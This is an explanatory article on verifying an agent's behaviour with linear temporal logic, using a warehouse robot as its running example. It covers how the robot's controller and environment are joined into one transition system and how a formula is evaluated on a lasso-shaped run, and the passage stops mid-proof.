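# Model checking an AI agent's behaviour in its environment with linear temporal logic

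## What does it mean to check an agent's behaviour against a temporal formula?

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a requirement written in a formal language. Engineers apply it to hardware, communication protocols and parts of operating systems. It also applies to an agent, a system that chooses actions from its observations and memory, if someone describes the agent together with its environment. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions change and that determines what it observes. Requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic.

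Suppose a warehouse robot carries goods between shelves and charges at a dock, and its owner wants it never to be out of charge away from the dock. This requirement is about the sequence of situations that follows from the robot's choices, so it can't be checked by the common method of giving the controller one observation and judging the action it outputs. For example, a robot that drives on to the next shelf with its battery at 30 per cent will get home if the aisles are clear, but the same choice will leave it stranded if a pallet blocks the way back. A single snapshot could show the robot out of charge away from the dock, but no number of good snapshots can show that this never happens. For a requirement such as "the robot returns to the dock again and again", no single snapshot can show even a violation.

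Like most such robots, this one has no natural end to its work. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the theory of program correctness had dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop, and had neglected operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". The important property of an operating system is that it eventually grants every request it receives. To state such properties, Pnueli borrowed from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1990) credits Pnueli with bringing temporal logic to computer scientists. The 1977 paper defines a system broadly enough to include programs that drive robots, which it mentions, but all its worked examples are ordinary programs.

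### States, runs and traces

LTL needs a precise picture of what a behaviour is. The standard one starts from a Kripke structure, a graph with labels on its nodes. It has four parts:

- a finite set S of states;
- a set I of initial states, taken from S;
- a transition relation R, the set of pairs (s, s′) such that the system can move from s to s′ in one step;
- a labelling function L, which gives each state the set of basic facts true there, such as "dock" or "empty".

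For an agent, each state is a joint state, made up of the environment's state and the agent's memory at one moment. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) describes autonomous agents with Kripke structures in which every state must have at least one successor, so the system can always take another step. Systems that stop can still meet this requirement if a terminating execution is treated as an infinite one that repeats its final state, as in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985).

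A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … that begins in I and follows R at every step. Replacing each state by its labels gives the trace L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …. An LTL formula can describe only the trace, so the choice of labels limits which requirements it can express. For example, the simulated mine rover in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) has a single battery label, low_battery, which is true below 30 per cent of capacity. With that label, a formula can require the rover to head for the exit when its battery is low, but it cannot require the charge to stay above 10 per cent, because low_battery is true at both 29 per cent and 2 per cent.

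### The formulas and their meaning

The simplest formula is a single label p. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), φ ∨ ψ (or), φ → ψ (if φ then ψ), and the temporal formulas X φ (next), F φ (eventually), G φ (always), φ U ψ (until) and φ R ψ (release). Pnueli's 1977 system had only the temporal operators F and G; later versions added X, U and R.

A formula is true or false at a position of an infinite trace, counting from 0. A label p holds at position i if it belongs to the set of labels there, and the ordinary connectives work position by position. The temporal operators look ahead. These are the definitions that Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL*, give, restricted to infinite traces:

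- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- F φ holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- G φ holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
- φ R ψ holds at i if, for every j ≥ i, either ψ holds at j or φ holds at some position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The present counts as part of the future, so F dock is already true when the robot is on the dock. The release formula φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first position where φ holds, or forever if φ never does. Release is the dual of until, so ¬(φ U ψ) is equivalent to ¬φ R ¬ψ.

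In the trace below, the robot leaves the dock, visits a shelf, comes back just as its battery goes flat, recharges and then stays on the dock for ever.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | dock | none | shelf | none | dock, empty | dock |
| empty → dock | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| X dock | false | false | false | true | true | true |
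| F shelf | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| ¬empty U shelf | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| shelf R ¬empty | true | true | true | false | false | true |

The owner's requirement is G (empty → dock), which means that at every position, if the battery is empty, then the robot is at the dock. The row for empty → dock is true throughout, so the trace satisfies the requirement. If the battery had run flat one step earlier, at position 3, the trace would have violated it.

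The row for F shelf is easiest to fill in from the right. The robot never visits a shelf after position 2, so F shelf is false from position 3 on. Therefore G F shelf, "the robot visits a shelf again and again", fails at position 0, even though F shelf holds there.

The last two rows differ at the end. At position 0 both are true, because the battery lasts until the shelf visit. At position 3 both are false, because the battery is about to run flat and there is no later shelf visit. From position 5 the battery never runs flat again, so release is true, but until is false because it requires a shelf visit and none occurs.

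### Safety and liveness

"Never out of charge away from the dock" and "returns to the dock again and again" fail in different ways. The violation of "never" happens at an identifiable moment. A robot that has not returned yet may still do so tomorrow. Computer scientists speak of safety properties and liveness properties, informally "nothing bad happens" and "something good happens", and Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states:

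- A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could repair the damage.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies the property.

The continuation in the definition of liveness can be any sequence of states, including one the system could not produce. F dock is therefore a liveness property even if a robot with a flat battery in the middle of an aisle has no way back to its dock. Whether the robot can get back depends on its Kripke structure.

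Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬empty U shelf has a safety part (the battery does not run flat before the first shelf visit) and a liveness part (a shelf visit happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let M contain every sequence except those in Q but outside P. The sequences in both Q and M are exactly those in P, so it remains to show that M is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning would have all of its continuations in Q but outside P. Removing those continuations from Q would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which is impossible because Q is the smallest.

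A finite log can be enough to prove that the robot broke a safety requirement, but never that it broke a liveness requirement. Deciding what to conclude from an unfinished run is a separate problem.

### Formulas that recur

Few people write temporal formulas from scratch. Most requirements on agents are variations on a handful of patterns.

| Pattern | Formula | Warehouse example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
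| Avoid | G ¬a | Never enter the loading bay | Safety |
| Reach | F a | Get to the shelf at some point | Liveness |
| Reach repeatedly | G F a | Return to the dock again and again | Liveness |
| Respond | G (a → F b) | Whenever an order arrives, deliver it eventually | Liveness |
| Do a before b | ¬b U a | Do not deliver before scanning the parcel | Both |

The battery requirement is an instance of "avoid", where the robot must avoid having an empty battery away from the dock. The formula in the last row also requires the robot to scan a parcel at some point. If scanning is optional, the right operator is weak until, which the reference page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines by p W q = G p ∨ (p U q). The formula then becomes ¬b W a, which is a pure safety property.

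*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 specification patterns, starting from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. It shows by example how easily a formula goes wrong. A robot has to visit the kitchen and the office, in that order, and an expert writes F (kitchen ∧ F office). A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula, although it went to the office first. Adding a second condition, ¬office U kitchen, fixes this.

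The English sentence can also be the weak point. Two of the researchers independently matched 436 existing robot requirements to patterns, and found 66 that the catalogue could not express and 102 that were ambiguous. Neither had flagged the remaining 268 as ambiguous, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of them, even though they had designed the catalogue. This suggests that a good part of the risk in model checking lies in the step before the algorithm starts.

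Automatic translation doesn't remove the risk. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct if it is satisfied by exactly the same traces as the intended formula. Their translator, a model small enough to run on board a robot, correctly translated about 80 per cent of 678 test instructions.

### The model-checking problem

Given a Kripke structure K and a formula φ, the model-checking problem is to decide whether K satisfies φ, meaning that every run of K has a trace that satisfies φ. A run that violates φ is a counterexample. Engineers often find a counterexample more useful than confirmation that K satisfies φ, because it shows step by step how the robot became stranded.

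Because a structure satisfies a formula only if every run does, it may satisfy neither φ nor ¬φ. For example, if the warehouse robot's battery runs flat in some runs but not in others, then neither "the battery runs flat at some point" nor its negation is true of all runs. This cannot happen when the structure has only one run, since a single trace satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ.

Pnueli's paper already gave an algorithm for checking the respond pattern, G (p → F q), over the infinitely long runs of a finite system. If we ignore a fairness condition that Pnueli placed on runs, the algorithm first finds every reachable state where p holds and q does not. It then deletes every state where q holds from the graph and checks whether an infinite path still starts at one of the states it found. If one does, the system can continue from p forever without reaching q, and that path, preceded by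 a route from an initial state, is a counterexample. If none does, every run through those states must eventually reach a q-state. Because the graph is finite, an infinite path has to revisit some state, so the algorithm only needs to look for a cycle reachable from one of those states in the remaining graph. Arbitrary LTL formulas need a more general algorithm, which uses automata.

The verdict is either yes or no, which is sometimes too coarse. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being Correct Is Not Enough*, point out that "always p" can fail because p is false only finitely often, false infinitely often but also true infinitely often, true only finitely often, or never true. LTL treats all of these as the same failure, so a robot that strands itself once in its life gets the same verdict as one that does so every day. They also point out that in a requirement of the form "if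 the environment behaves as assumed, the agent does its job", the whole formula is true whenever the assumption fails, whatever the agent does. Their remedy is a version of LTL with five truth values instead of two.

### How to state the cost of a check

Model checking is a decision problem, a type of question with a yes-or-no answer for each input. Theorists sort such problems into complexity classes by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Five classes matter for LTL:

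- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's size, which is the usual standard for "feasible".
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
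- NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve very fast, in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's size.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP into P. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but no one has proved that P differs from NP. Of the five classes, coNP has the most direct link to model checking, because a counterexample proves that the answer is "no". When a structure is simple enough that every failure has a short counterexample, checking it is in coNP.

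## How do an agent and its environment together produce a transition system?

A model checker needs a Kripke structure, but engineers usually start with separate descriptions of the agent and its environment. A standard construction combines the two descriptions into a Kripke structure. This structure is also called a transition system, particularly in books such as *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) that label each transition with an action.

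### The two descriptions

The environment has four parts:

- a finite set E of states;
- a finite set of actions that the agent can take;
- an observation function obs, where obs(e) is what the agent perceives when the environment is in state e;
- a transition function τ, where τ(e, a) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state e.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) describes environments in this way, but with vectors of real numbers as states. The construction still works, but it gives an infinite graph that no algorithm can search state by state.

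The agent has three parts:

- a finite set M of memory states, one of which is the initial one;
- an action function act, where act(m, o) is the action the agent takes when its memory is m and it observes o;
- an update function upd, where upd(m, o) is its memory afterwards.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent a finite-state controller. In the lecture notes *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (Leuştean, 2024), the agent instead updates its memory with the new observation first, then picks an action based only on its memory. Any agent of the first kind fits this form if its memory also holds the latest observation.

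"Memory" here means everything inside the agent that can affect what it does later. If the agent consults a clock, for example, the clock reading is part of its memory.

The warehouse robot works on a line of three positions: dock (D), aisle (A) and shelf (S). Its battery holds a charge from 0 to 4, so the environment has 3 × 5 = 15 states. The robot has three actions. It can drive outward (towards the shelf), drive inward (towards the dock) or charge. Each drive covers one position and costs one unit, and charging fills the battery to 4 in a single step. A drive with an empty battery has no effect. The robot observes its position and, at the dock, whether the battery is full. All five aisle states therefore look the same to it. Its memory is a mode, either "out" or "back", and these rules define both of its functions:

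| Observation | Mode | Action | New mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, battery not full | either | charge | out |
| Dock, battery full | either | drive outward | unchanged |
| Aisle | out | drive outward | out |
| Aisle | back | drive inward | back |
| Shelf | either | drive inward | back |

### Joining them

The state of the environment does not settle what happens next. In the aisle with charge 2, the robot goes on to the shelf if its mode is "out" and returns to the dock if its mode is "back". The graph therefore needs joint states, pairs (e, m) of an environment state and a memory state. The construction goes as follows:

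1. Take every pair in E × M as a possible joint state.
2. For each pair (e, m), find the observation o = obs(e), the action a = act(m, o) and the new memory m′ = upd(m, o).
3. For every state e′ in τ(e, a), add a transition from (e, m) to (e′, m′).
4. Label each joint state with the basic facts that are true there.
5. Follow the transitions from the initial joint states and discard every joint state that they never reach.

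The resulting transition system has at most |E| × |M| states, which for the robot is 15 × 2 = 30. Each extra bit of memory doubles this bound. *Principles of Model Checking* mentions a model of a train, made of 1,421 state machines, with 10⁴⁷⁶ states. A program can avoid building unreachable states by generating each joint state only when a transition leads to it.

Suppose the robot starts in the aisle with charge 2, on its way back. Writing a joint state as (position, charge, mode), we get this run:

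| Step | Joint state | Labels | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (A, 2, back) | aisle | drive inward |
| 1 | (D, 1, back) | dock, low | charge |
| 2 | (D, 4, out) | dock | drive outward |
| 3 | (A, 3, out) | aisle | drive outward |
| 4 | (S, 2, out) | shelf | drive inward |
| 5 | (A, 1, back) | aisle, low | drive inward |
| 6 | (D, 0, back) | dock, low, empty | charge |
| 7 | (D, 4, out) | dock | drive outward |

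The joint state at step 7 is the same as at step 2, so from there the robot repeats steps 2 to 6 forever. Only 7 of the 30 joint states are reachable.

Discarding the unreachable states can change the verdict. The owner's requirement, G (empty → dock), fails immediately in the four of the 30 joint states where the robot has charge 0 in the aisle or at the shelf, in either mode. None of the four is reachable from (A, 2, back), so the robot satisfies the requirement, although its battery is empty when it reaches the dock. If it started at (A, 1, out), it would arrive at the shelf with an empty battery and stay there.

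### Choosing the labels

The robot has five labels: dock, aisle and shelf for its position, "low" for a charge of at most 1, and "empty" for a charge of 0. An owner can also use these labels to specify a safety margin, G (low → dock), which fails at step 5. As with the mine rover's single battery label, the labels don't distinguish some levels of charge. The robot produces the same trace whether it starts at the dock in mode "back" with charge 2 or 3, because in both cases it charges to 4 and sets off.

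A theorem in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (2009) states this limit exactly for formulas without the operator X. Two states satisfy the same such formulas if and only if the same traces start from them, ignoring immediate repetitions of the same labels. To tell the two starting charges apart, the modeller has to add a label, such as one for a charge of at least 3.

A fact without its own label can sometimes be recovered from other labels. *Principles of Model Checking* describes a small circuit with an input bit x, a register r and an output bit y. The register changes to 1 when x is 1 and then stays at 1, and y is 1 exactly when x and r are equal. Katoen's lecture slides, *Transition Systems* (2007), use the requirement "once the register is one, it remains one" as an example of what labels for all three bits can express. If the label for r is removed, the formula (x ∧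 y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y) can replace it, because the register is 1 exactly when x and y are equal. The book's conclusion that properties of the register are no longer expressible without the label is therefore too strong for this circuit.

Labels describe states, but some requirements are about actions, such as "never charge twice in a row". *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes the system with pairs of an environment state and an action, so that an LTL goal can refer to either. The warehouse robot does not need these pairs because its joint state already determines its action, so the label "charging" can go directly on the joint states in which it charges. If the agent picked actions at random, the state would have to record which action it picked.

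The same construction works for software agents. For agents built on language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) describes states that hold the task's progress, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with labels such as "authenticated" and "budget_exceeded". With such labels, the formula G (¬auth → ¬access) forbids the agent from accessing data while unauthenticated.

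### When the whole history matters

An older, more abstract model does not assume that the agent or the environment has finite memory. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne used it to study how hard it is to design an agent for a task. In Stewart's version, from *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, an environment has a finite set of states E with an initial state e₀, a finite set of actions and a state transformer function τ. This function takes the entire history so far, e₀ a₁ e₁ a₂ … eₙ, and the next action, and returns the set of possible next states. The agent is a function σ from histories to actions, and it may also stop.

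We build the runs of the combined system one step at a time. The sequence (e₀) is a run. If ρ is a run, σ(ρ) = a and e is in τ(ρ, a), then ρ followed by a and e is also a run. The agent is deterministic, but the environment may have several possible responses. Since the next step can depend on everything before it, each node of the graph must be a whole history. There are infinitely many histories, even with only a few states and actions.

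A short summary of the history is often enough. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) gives an example with six environment states and four actions, in which the agent may not use any action twice. The current state does not show which actions remain, but a record of the actions already used does. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible records, so pairing them with the six states gives an ordinary environment with at most 6 × 16 = 96 states that behaves in the same way.

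An agent can also summarise its history by keeping only the most recent part. Laurence and colleagues study "k-reactive" agents, whose choice depends only on the last k environment states and the actions between them. They turn each of these recent histories into a single state of a new environment, in which the agent needs no memory. This can create more states than the agent needs. For the warehouse robot, a window of two environment states and one action allows up to 15 × 3 × 15 = 675 combinations, but the robot only needs to remember whether it is on its way out or back, which the mode records with two values.

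In other cases no window is long enough. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a maze in which the first observation is a cue, left or right. The agent can wait for any number of steps before it runs down the corridor, where it observes the same cue again. A window of k steps no longer contains the first cue if the agent waits longer than k steps, but the state of a three-state automaton (no cue yet, left, right) still records it. The maze is a regular decision process, an environment that depends on history only through the state of a finite automaton that reads each action and observation. Adding the automaton's state to the environment's state removes the dependence on history. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) does this for rules about the past written in a temporal logic, and obtains an ordinary Markov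 decision process, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

Finite memory can replace the full history exactly when histories can be divided into finitely many classes, where all histories in a class allow the same futures. This is impossible if the system has to count without a limit. Suppose a gate opens only when the robot has dropped off exactly as many parcels as it has collected so far, and suppose the memory has n possible values. Among the n + 1 histories in which the robot has collected 0, 1, 2, …, n parcels and dropped none, two must have the same memory value. Call their parcel counts i and j, with i < j. After i drop-offs, the memory values are still equal, but the gate should open in the first case and stay shut in the second. This problem does not arise if the warehouse never holds more than a fixed number of parcels.

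Checking can be impossible if the environment's next state can depend on an unlimited history. Stewart lets a program compute τ, as long as it runs in time polynomial in the length of the history, and notes that questions about unbounded runs are then generally undecidable, by a reduction from the halting problem. For example, given any computer program, we can build an environment with one action and two states, "fine" and "bad". After n actions, τ simulates the program for n steps and returns "bad" if it has halted by then, and "fine" otherwise. The agent avoids "bad" forever exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

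Stewart therefore limits runs to a fixed number of actions b. Every history then fits into a finite memory, but the memory may have to be huge. With 3 possible actions and 15 environment states, there are up to 45⁵, or about 185 million, histories after five actions.

The agent also affects whether the transition system is finite. Chakraborty and colleagues show that an agent whose choices depend on its whole history produces an infinite graph of pairs (state, history), whereas a finite-state controller produces a finite graph. They also prove that if some agent avoids the bad states forever with probability greater than a given threshold, then some agent with finite memory does so too. However, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an agent exists.

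### One path, many paths or probabilities

When the agent and the environment both have finite memory, the shape of the joint structure depends on how much nondeterminism their descriptions allow. If act and upd are functions and τ always returns a single state, every joint state has exactly one successor. With one initial state, the structure is a single path that eventually returns to a state it has already visited, because the number of states is finite. With several initial states, there is one run for each, and these runs may merge.

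Now suppose a pallet sometimes blocks the way from the aisle to the dock. When that happens, the robot stays in the aisle and wastes one unit of charge. For an inward drive from the aisle, τ now returns two states instead of one as long as the battery is not empty, so the graph branches:

| Joint state | Way clear | Way blocked |
|---|---|---|
| (A, 2, back) | (D, 1, back) | (A, 1, back) |
| (A, 1, back) | (D, 0, back) | (A, 0, back) |

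All other transitions from the seven original states stay the same. The only new reachable joint state is (A, 0, back), which leads back to itself because the robot can no longer move. The graph has 8 states and 10 transitions but infinitely many runs, since the pallet can appear on any of the robot's trips. The requirement G (empty → dock) now fails. The shortest counterexample is (A, 2, back), (A, 1, back), (A, 0, back), where the pallet blocks the way twice in a row.

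A branching graph shows what can happen but not how likely it is. *Principles of Model Checking* stresses this point and lists several reasons for leaving choices open, including an unpredictable environment and details the designer hasn't settled. A choice can also appear because the modeller left something out. If we removed the mode from the robot's joint states, the state "aisle, charge 2" would have two successors, even though the real robot never has a choice there. Some paths through that graph would be runs the robot can't produce, so a counterexample might be false.

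If the probabilities are known, the joint structure becomes a Markov chain, a graph in which each transition has a probability and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) reserve the word "stochastic" for environments of this kind. The agent may also act at random. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014), the agent draws an action from a distribution that depends on its memory, the environment draws its next state, and the agent then draws its new memory after seeing the new observation. The probability of moving from (e, m) to (e′, m′) is therefore

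Σₐ P(a | m) · P(e′ | e, a) · P(m′ | m, obs(e′), a),

where the sum runs over all actions a. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof, for agents that choose actions at random but update their memory by a fixed rule, that this kind of construction does not change the behaviour. The separate system and the joint one multiply the same factors at every step, so they give every finite sequence of states, memories and actions the same probability.

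Suppose the pallet blocks each attempt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Whatever happens on the first trip, the robot reaches (A, 1, back), where a single blockage strands it. If it gets through, it charges, visits the shelf and returns to (A, 1, back). The probability that it gets through on each of its first n visits to this state is 0.9ⁿ, which is below one half for n = 7 and tends to 0 as n grows. The Markov chain therefore shows that the robot ends up stranded with probability 1. Ordinary LTL model checking would still reject "the robot is eventually stranded", because the graph contains the run on which the way is always clear. It would also reject the negation, because the robot is stranded on other runs.

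The outcome is different when the risk does not recur. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a robot on a grid that sees only the colour of its cell and must never enter certain cells. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A controller with four memory states moves right three times and then moves up and down between two cells. The three moves all succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and if they do, the robot is safe from then on.

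## Why does a deterministic run end in a loop, and how is a formula evaluated on it?

Without the pallet, the warehouse robot has exactly one run, which repeats steps 2 to 6 forever. Every deterministic system with finitely many joint states ends in a loop, so an algorithm can evaluate a formula on the infinite run by checking only finitely many states.

### Why the run must repeat

Suppose the joint system has N states and each state has exactly one successor. Call its run s₀ s₁ s₂ …. There are only N states, so by the pigeonhole principle the first N + 1 entries, s₀ to s_N, must include a repeat. Let j be the first step at which the system repeats a state, and let i be the earlier step at which it was in that state, so that sᵢ = sⱼ and i < j ≤ N.

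Equal states have equal successors, so sᵢ₊₁ = sⱼ₊₁, then sᵢ₊₂ = sⱼ₊₂, and so on forever. The run therefore has two parts:

- a stem, s₀ … sᵢ₋₁, which occurs once;
- a loop, sᵢ … sⱼ₋₁, which repeats forever.

Computer scientists call a run of this shape a lasso, or an ultimately periodic run. The stem has i states and the loop has j − i. Together they have j distinct states, so a lasso has at most N states. For the robot, i = 2 and j = 7, so the stem has two states, (A, 2, back) and (D, 1, back), and the loop has five.

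Any infinite run through a finite graph returns to some state, even if the graph is not deterministic. Determinism is needed to show that the run then repeats itself, because a run can leave a state with two successors differently on the next visit. With the pallet in the model, for example, the robot can pass through (A, 1, back) a hundred times and get stranded on the next visit.

A run can visit all N states before it repeats, and N can be very large even for a simple system. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko et al., 2006) gives the example of a binary counter, which takes exponentially many steps to loop. A 40-bit counter goes through about 1.1 trillion values before it repeats. An agent that uses a pseudorandom number generator is also deterministic if the generator's internal state counts as part of the agent's memory, but its loop may be as long as the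 generator's period or longer.

The argument works from any starting state. The robot's full graph has 30 joint states, including unreachable ones, and each has one arrow out, so following the arrows always leads into a loop. From 22 of the states, the robot ends up in the five-state loop. From the other 8, it gets stuck in (A, 0, out), (A, 0, back) or (S, 0, back), each of which leads back to itself.

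### A repeated observation is not a repeated joint state

The robot is in the aisle at both step 0 and step 3, but it has not completed a loop, because its mode was "back" at step 0 and is "out" at step 3. It therefore drives on to the shelf. Someone who tracked only the robot's position might conclude that it repeats aisle, dock, dock forever and never visits a shelf.

Tracking the agent's memory as well is not enough to identify the loop. At steps 0 and 5 the robot observes the aisle in mode "back" and drives inward, but its charge is 2 at step 0 and 1 at step 5, so only the second drive brings it to the dock with an empty battery. If we took steps 0 to 4 as the loop, no state in it would have the label "empty", and F empty would be evaluated as false although it is true.

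Practical tools often have to rely on repeated observations because they can't see the full state of the environment. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, a documentation page for a platform that runs software-writing agents, describes a monitor that can halt an agent when the same action has produced the same observation at least four times. The monitor also reacts when two action-observation pairs alternate for six or more cycles. These are reasonable signs that an agent is wasting resources, but they don't prove that it would repeat itself forever. For example, an agent that keeps checking whether a long compilation has finished will get the same answer only until the compilation ends.

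Labels can also repeat in a simpler pattern than joint states do. If the robot had only its three position labels, its trace would repeat aisle, dock, dock, aisle, shelf from step 0, with no stem. This shorter description is correct, but proving that the pattern continues requires the joint states.

### Finding the loop

The simplest way to find the loop is to simulate the system and keep a table of the joint states visited so far, each with its step number. The program looks up each state before adding it. When the robot reaches (D, 4, out) at step 7, the table already lists that state under step 2, so the stem has 2 states and the loop has 7 − 2 = 5. The drawback is that the table has to hold the whole lasso.

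A two-pointer method stores only two joint states at a time. Donald Knuth credited it to Robert Floyd, although it does not appear in Floyd's published work. Two copies of the system start in the same state. In each round, the slow copy takes one step and the fast copy takes two, until both are in the same state again. After t rounds, they are at steps t and 2t. Their states match exactly when the slow copy has entered the loop and the distance between them, t, is a multiple of the loop's length. For the robot, this first happens at t = 5, when the copies are at steps 5 and 10 and both are in (A, 1, back).

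This meeting proves that there is a loop. To find where it begins, the program puts one copy back at step 0 and then moves both copies one step at a time. The distance between them is still a multiple of the loop's length, so they are in the same state as soon as the rear copy enters the loop. The robot's copies are at steps 0 and 5, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 7, where their states match. The stem therefore has 2 states, and the program finds the loop's length by going round it once more. The number of simulated steps is proportional to the length of the lasso, as with the table.

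The memory saving matters most for requirements that the program can check one state at a time, such as G (empty → dock). To evaluate other formulas, the program needs the labels of the whole lasso, as the evaluation algorithm below shows, but not the joint states.

### Runs that stop and memory that grows

Some agents finish their task and halt. Goranko (2009), in *Introduction to Temporal Logics for Specification and Verification*, makes such a run infinite by repeating the final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do. This gives a lasso whose loop is a single state. The warehouse robot's program never halts, but some of its runs also have this shape, such as the one from (A, 1, out) that leaves it stranded at the shelf.

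In a one-state loop, F p ("eventually p"), G p ("always p"), G F p ("p again and again") and F G p are all true if p is true at that state, and all false if it is not. The stranded robot therefore satisfies G F shelf, "the robot visits a shelf again and again", even though it never leaves the shelf. An owner who wants to rule this out can also require G F dock. For agents that do halt, the modeller can add a label such as "stopped".

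The pigeonhole argument does not apply if the agent's memory can grow without limit. Suppose the robot also counts its shelf visits. The count is 0 at step 2 and 1 at step 7, so the joint states at those steps now differ, and no joint state ever repeats. If the counter has 8 bits and returns to 0 after 255, the run is a lasso again, but its loop has 5 × 256 = 1,280 states. A language-model agent that adds every action and observation to an unlimited transcript also never repeats a joint state, because its memory is longer after every step.

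Growing memory is harmless if it affects neither the agent's actions nor the labels. If the robot never uses its count, the modeller can leave it out and recover the original seven states. But if the robot used the count to wait one step longer at the dock after each trip, the gaps between shelf visits would keep growing, and even the trace would have no repeating part.

### Evaluating a formula on the lasso

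Path checking is model checking on a single finite path or lasso. Markey and Schnoebelen (2003), in *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)*, considered several temporal logics and found that specialised algorithms can usually solve the problem efficiently. For LTL, the algorithm fills in a table with a row for each subformula and a column for each position on the lasso.

Positions run from 0 to n − 1, and the loop begins at position ℓ. The position after i is i + 1, except that the position after n − 1 is ℓ. For the robot, n = 7 and ℓ = 2. Seven columns are enough because the truth of a formula at a position depends only on the trace from there on, and the trace from position 7 on is identical to the trace from position 2 on.

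Two rules link the value of an "until" or "release" formula at one position to its value at the next:

- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at i, or if φ holds at i and φ U ψ holds at the next position.
- φ R ψ holds at i if ψ holds at i and, in addition, either φ holds at i or φ R ψ holds at the next position.

On a finite path, an algorithm can start at the end and go backwards, so the value at the next position is always known already. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Past and Bounds*, note that each step then updates each subformula in constant time. A loop has no end to start from, so the algorithm starts with a guess and corrects it:

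1. List the subformulas from the smallest to the largest, which is the formula itself, and fill in the rows in that order.
2. For a label, enter the positions where it is true. For ¬, ∧, ∨ and →, combine the earlier rows position by position.
3. For X φ, copy the value of φ from the next position.
4. For U, assume that the formula is false at the position after n − 1. For R, assume that it is true there. Go backwards through the loop from n − 1 to ℓ, applying the rule at each position.
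5. Replace the assumed value with the value just found at ℓ, and go backwards through the loop a second time. Then continue through the stem to position 0.
6. Read off the value of the whole formula at position 0.

F φ is short for "true U φ", so it starts from false and holds at position i if φ holds at i or F φ holds at the next position. G φ is short for "false R φ", so it starts from true and holds at i if φ holds at i and G φ holds at the next position.

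The table below works this out for F shelf on the robot's run. Each pass goes from right to left.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the lasso | stem | stem | loop | loop | loop | loop | loop |
| shelf | false | false | false | false | true | false | false |
| F shelf, first pass | | | true | true | true | false | false |
| F shelf, second pass and stem | true | true | true | true | true | true | true |

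The first pass gets positions 5 and 6 wrong. The robot has already passed the shelf at those positions, and the algorithm assumes that it never reaches the shelf after position 6. But position 6 leads back to position 2, from which the robot reaches the shelf. The second pass uses the value at position 2 to correct both entries.

### Why two passes are enough

The starting values matter because the rules alone don't always determine the answer. Biere and colleagues show this with F p on a single state that leads back to itself. If p is false there, the rule reduces to "F p is true if and only if F p is true", which holds whether F p is true or false. A program that accepted any consistent answer could therefore report that p eventually happens on a run where it never does. Starting from false avoids this. If p is true at that state, the rule for G p also allows both answers, but the correct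 one is true.

To prove that two passes are enough for φ U ψ, we can look at what the rule does at each position of the loop:

- If ψ holds, the value is true, whatever comes next.
- If neither φ nor ψ holds, the value is false, whatever comes next.
- If φ holds and ψ does not, the position copies its value from the next one.

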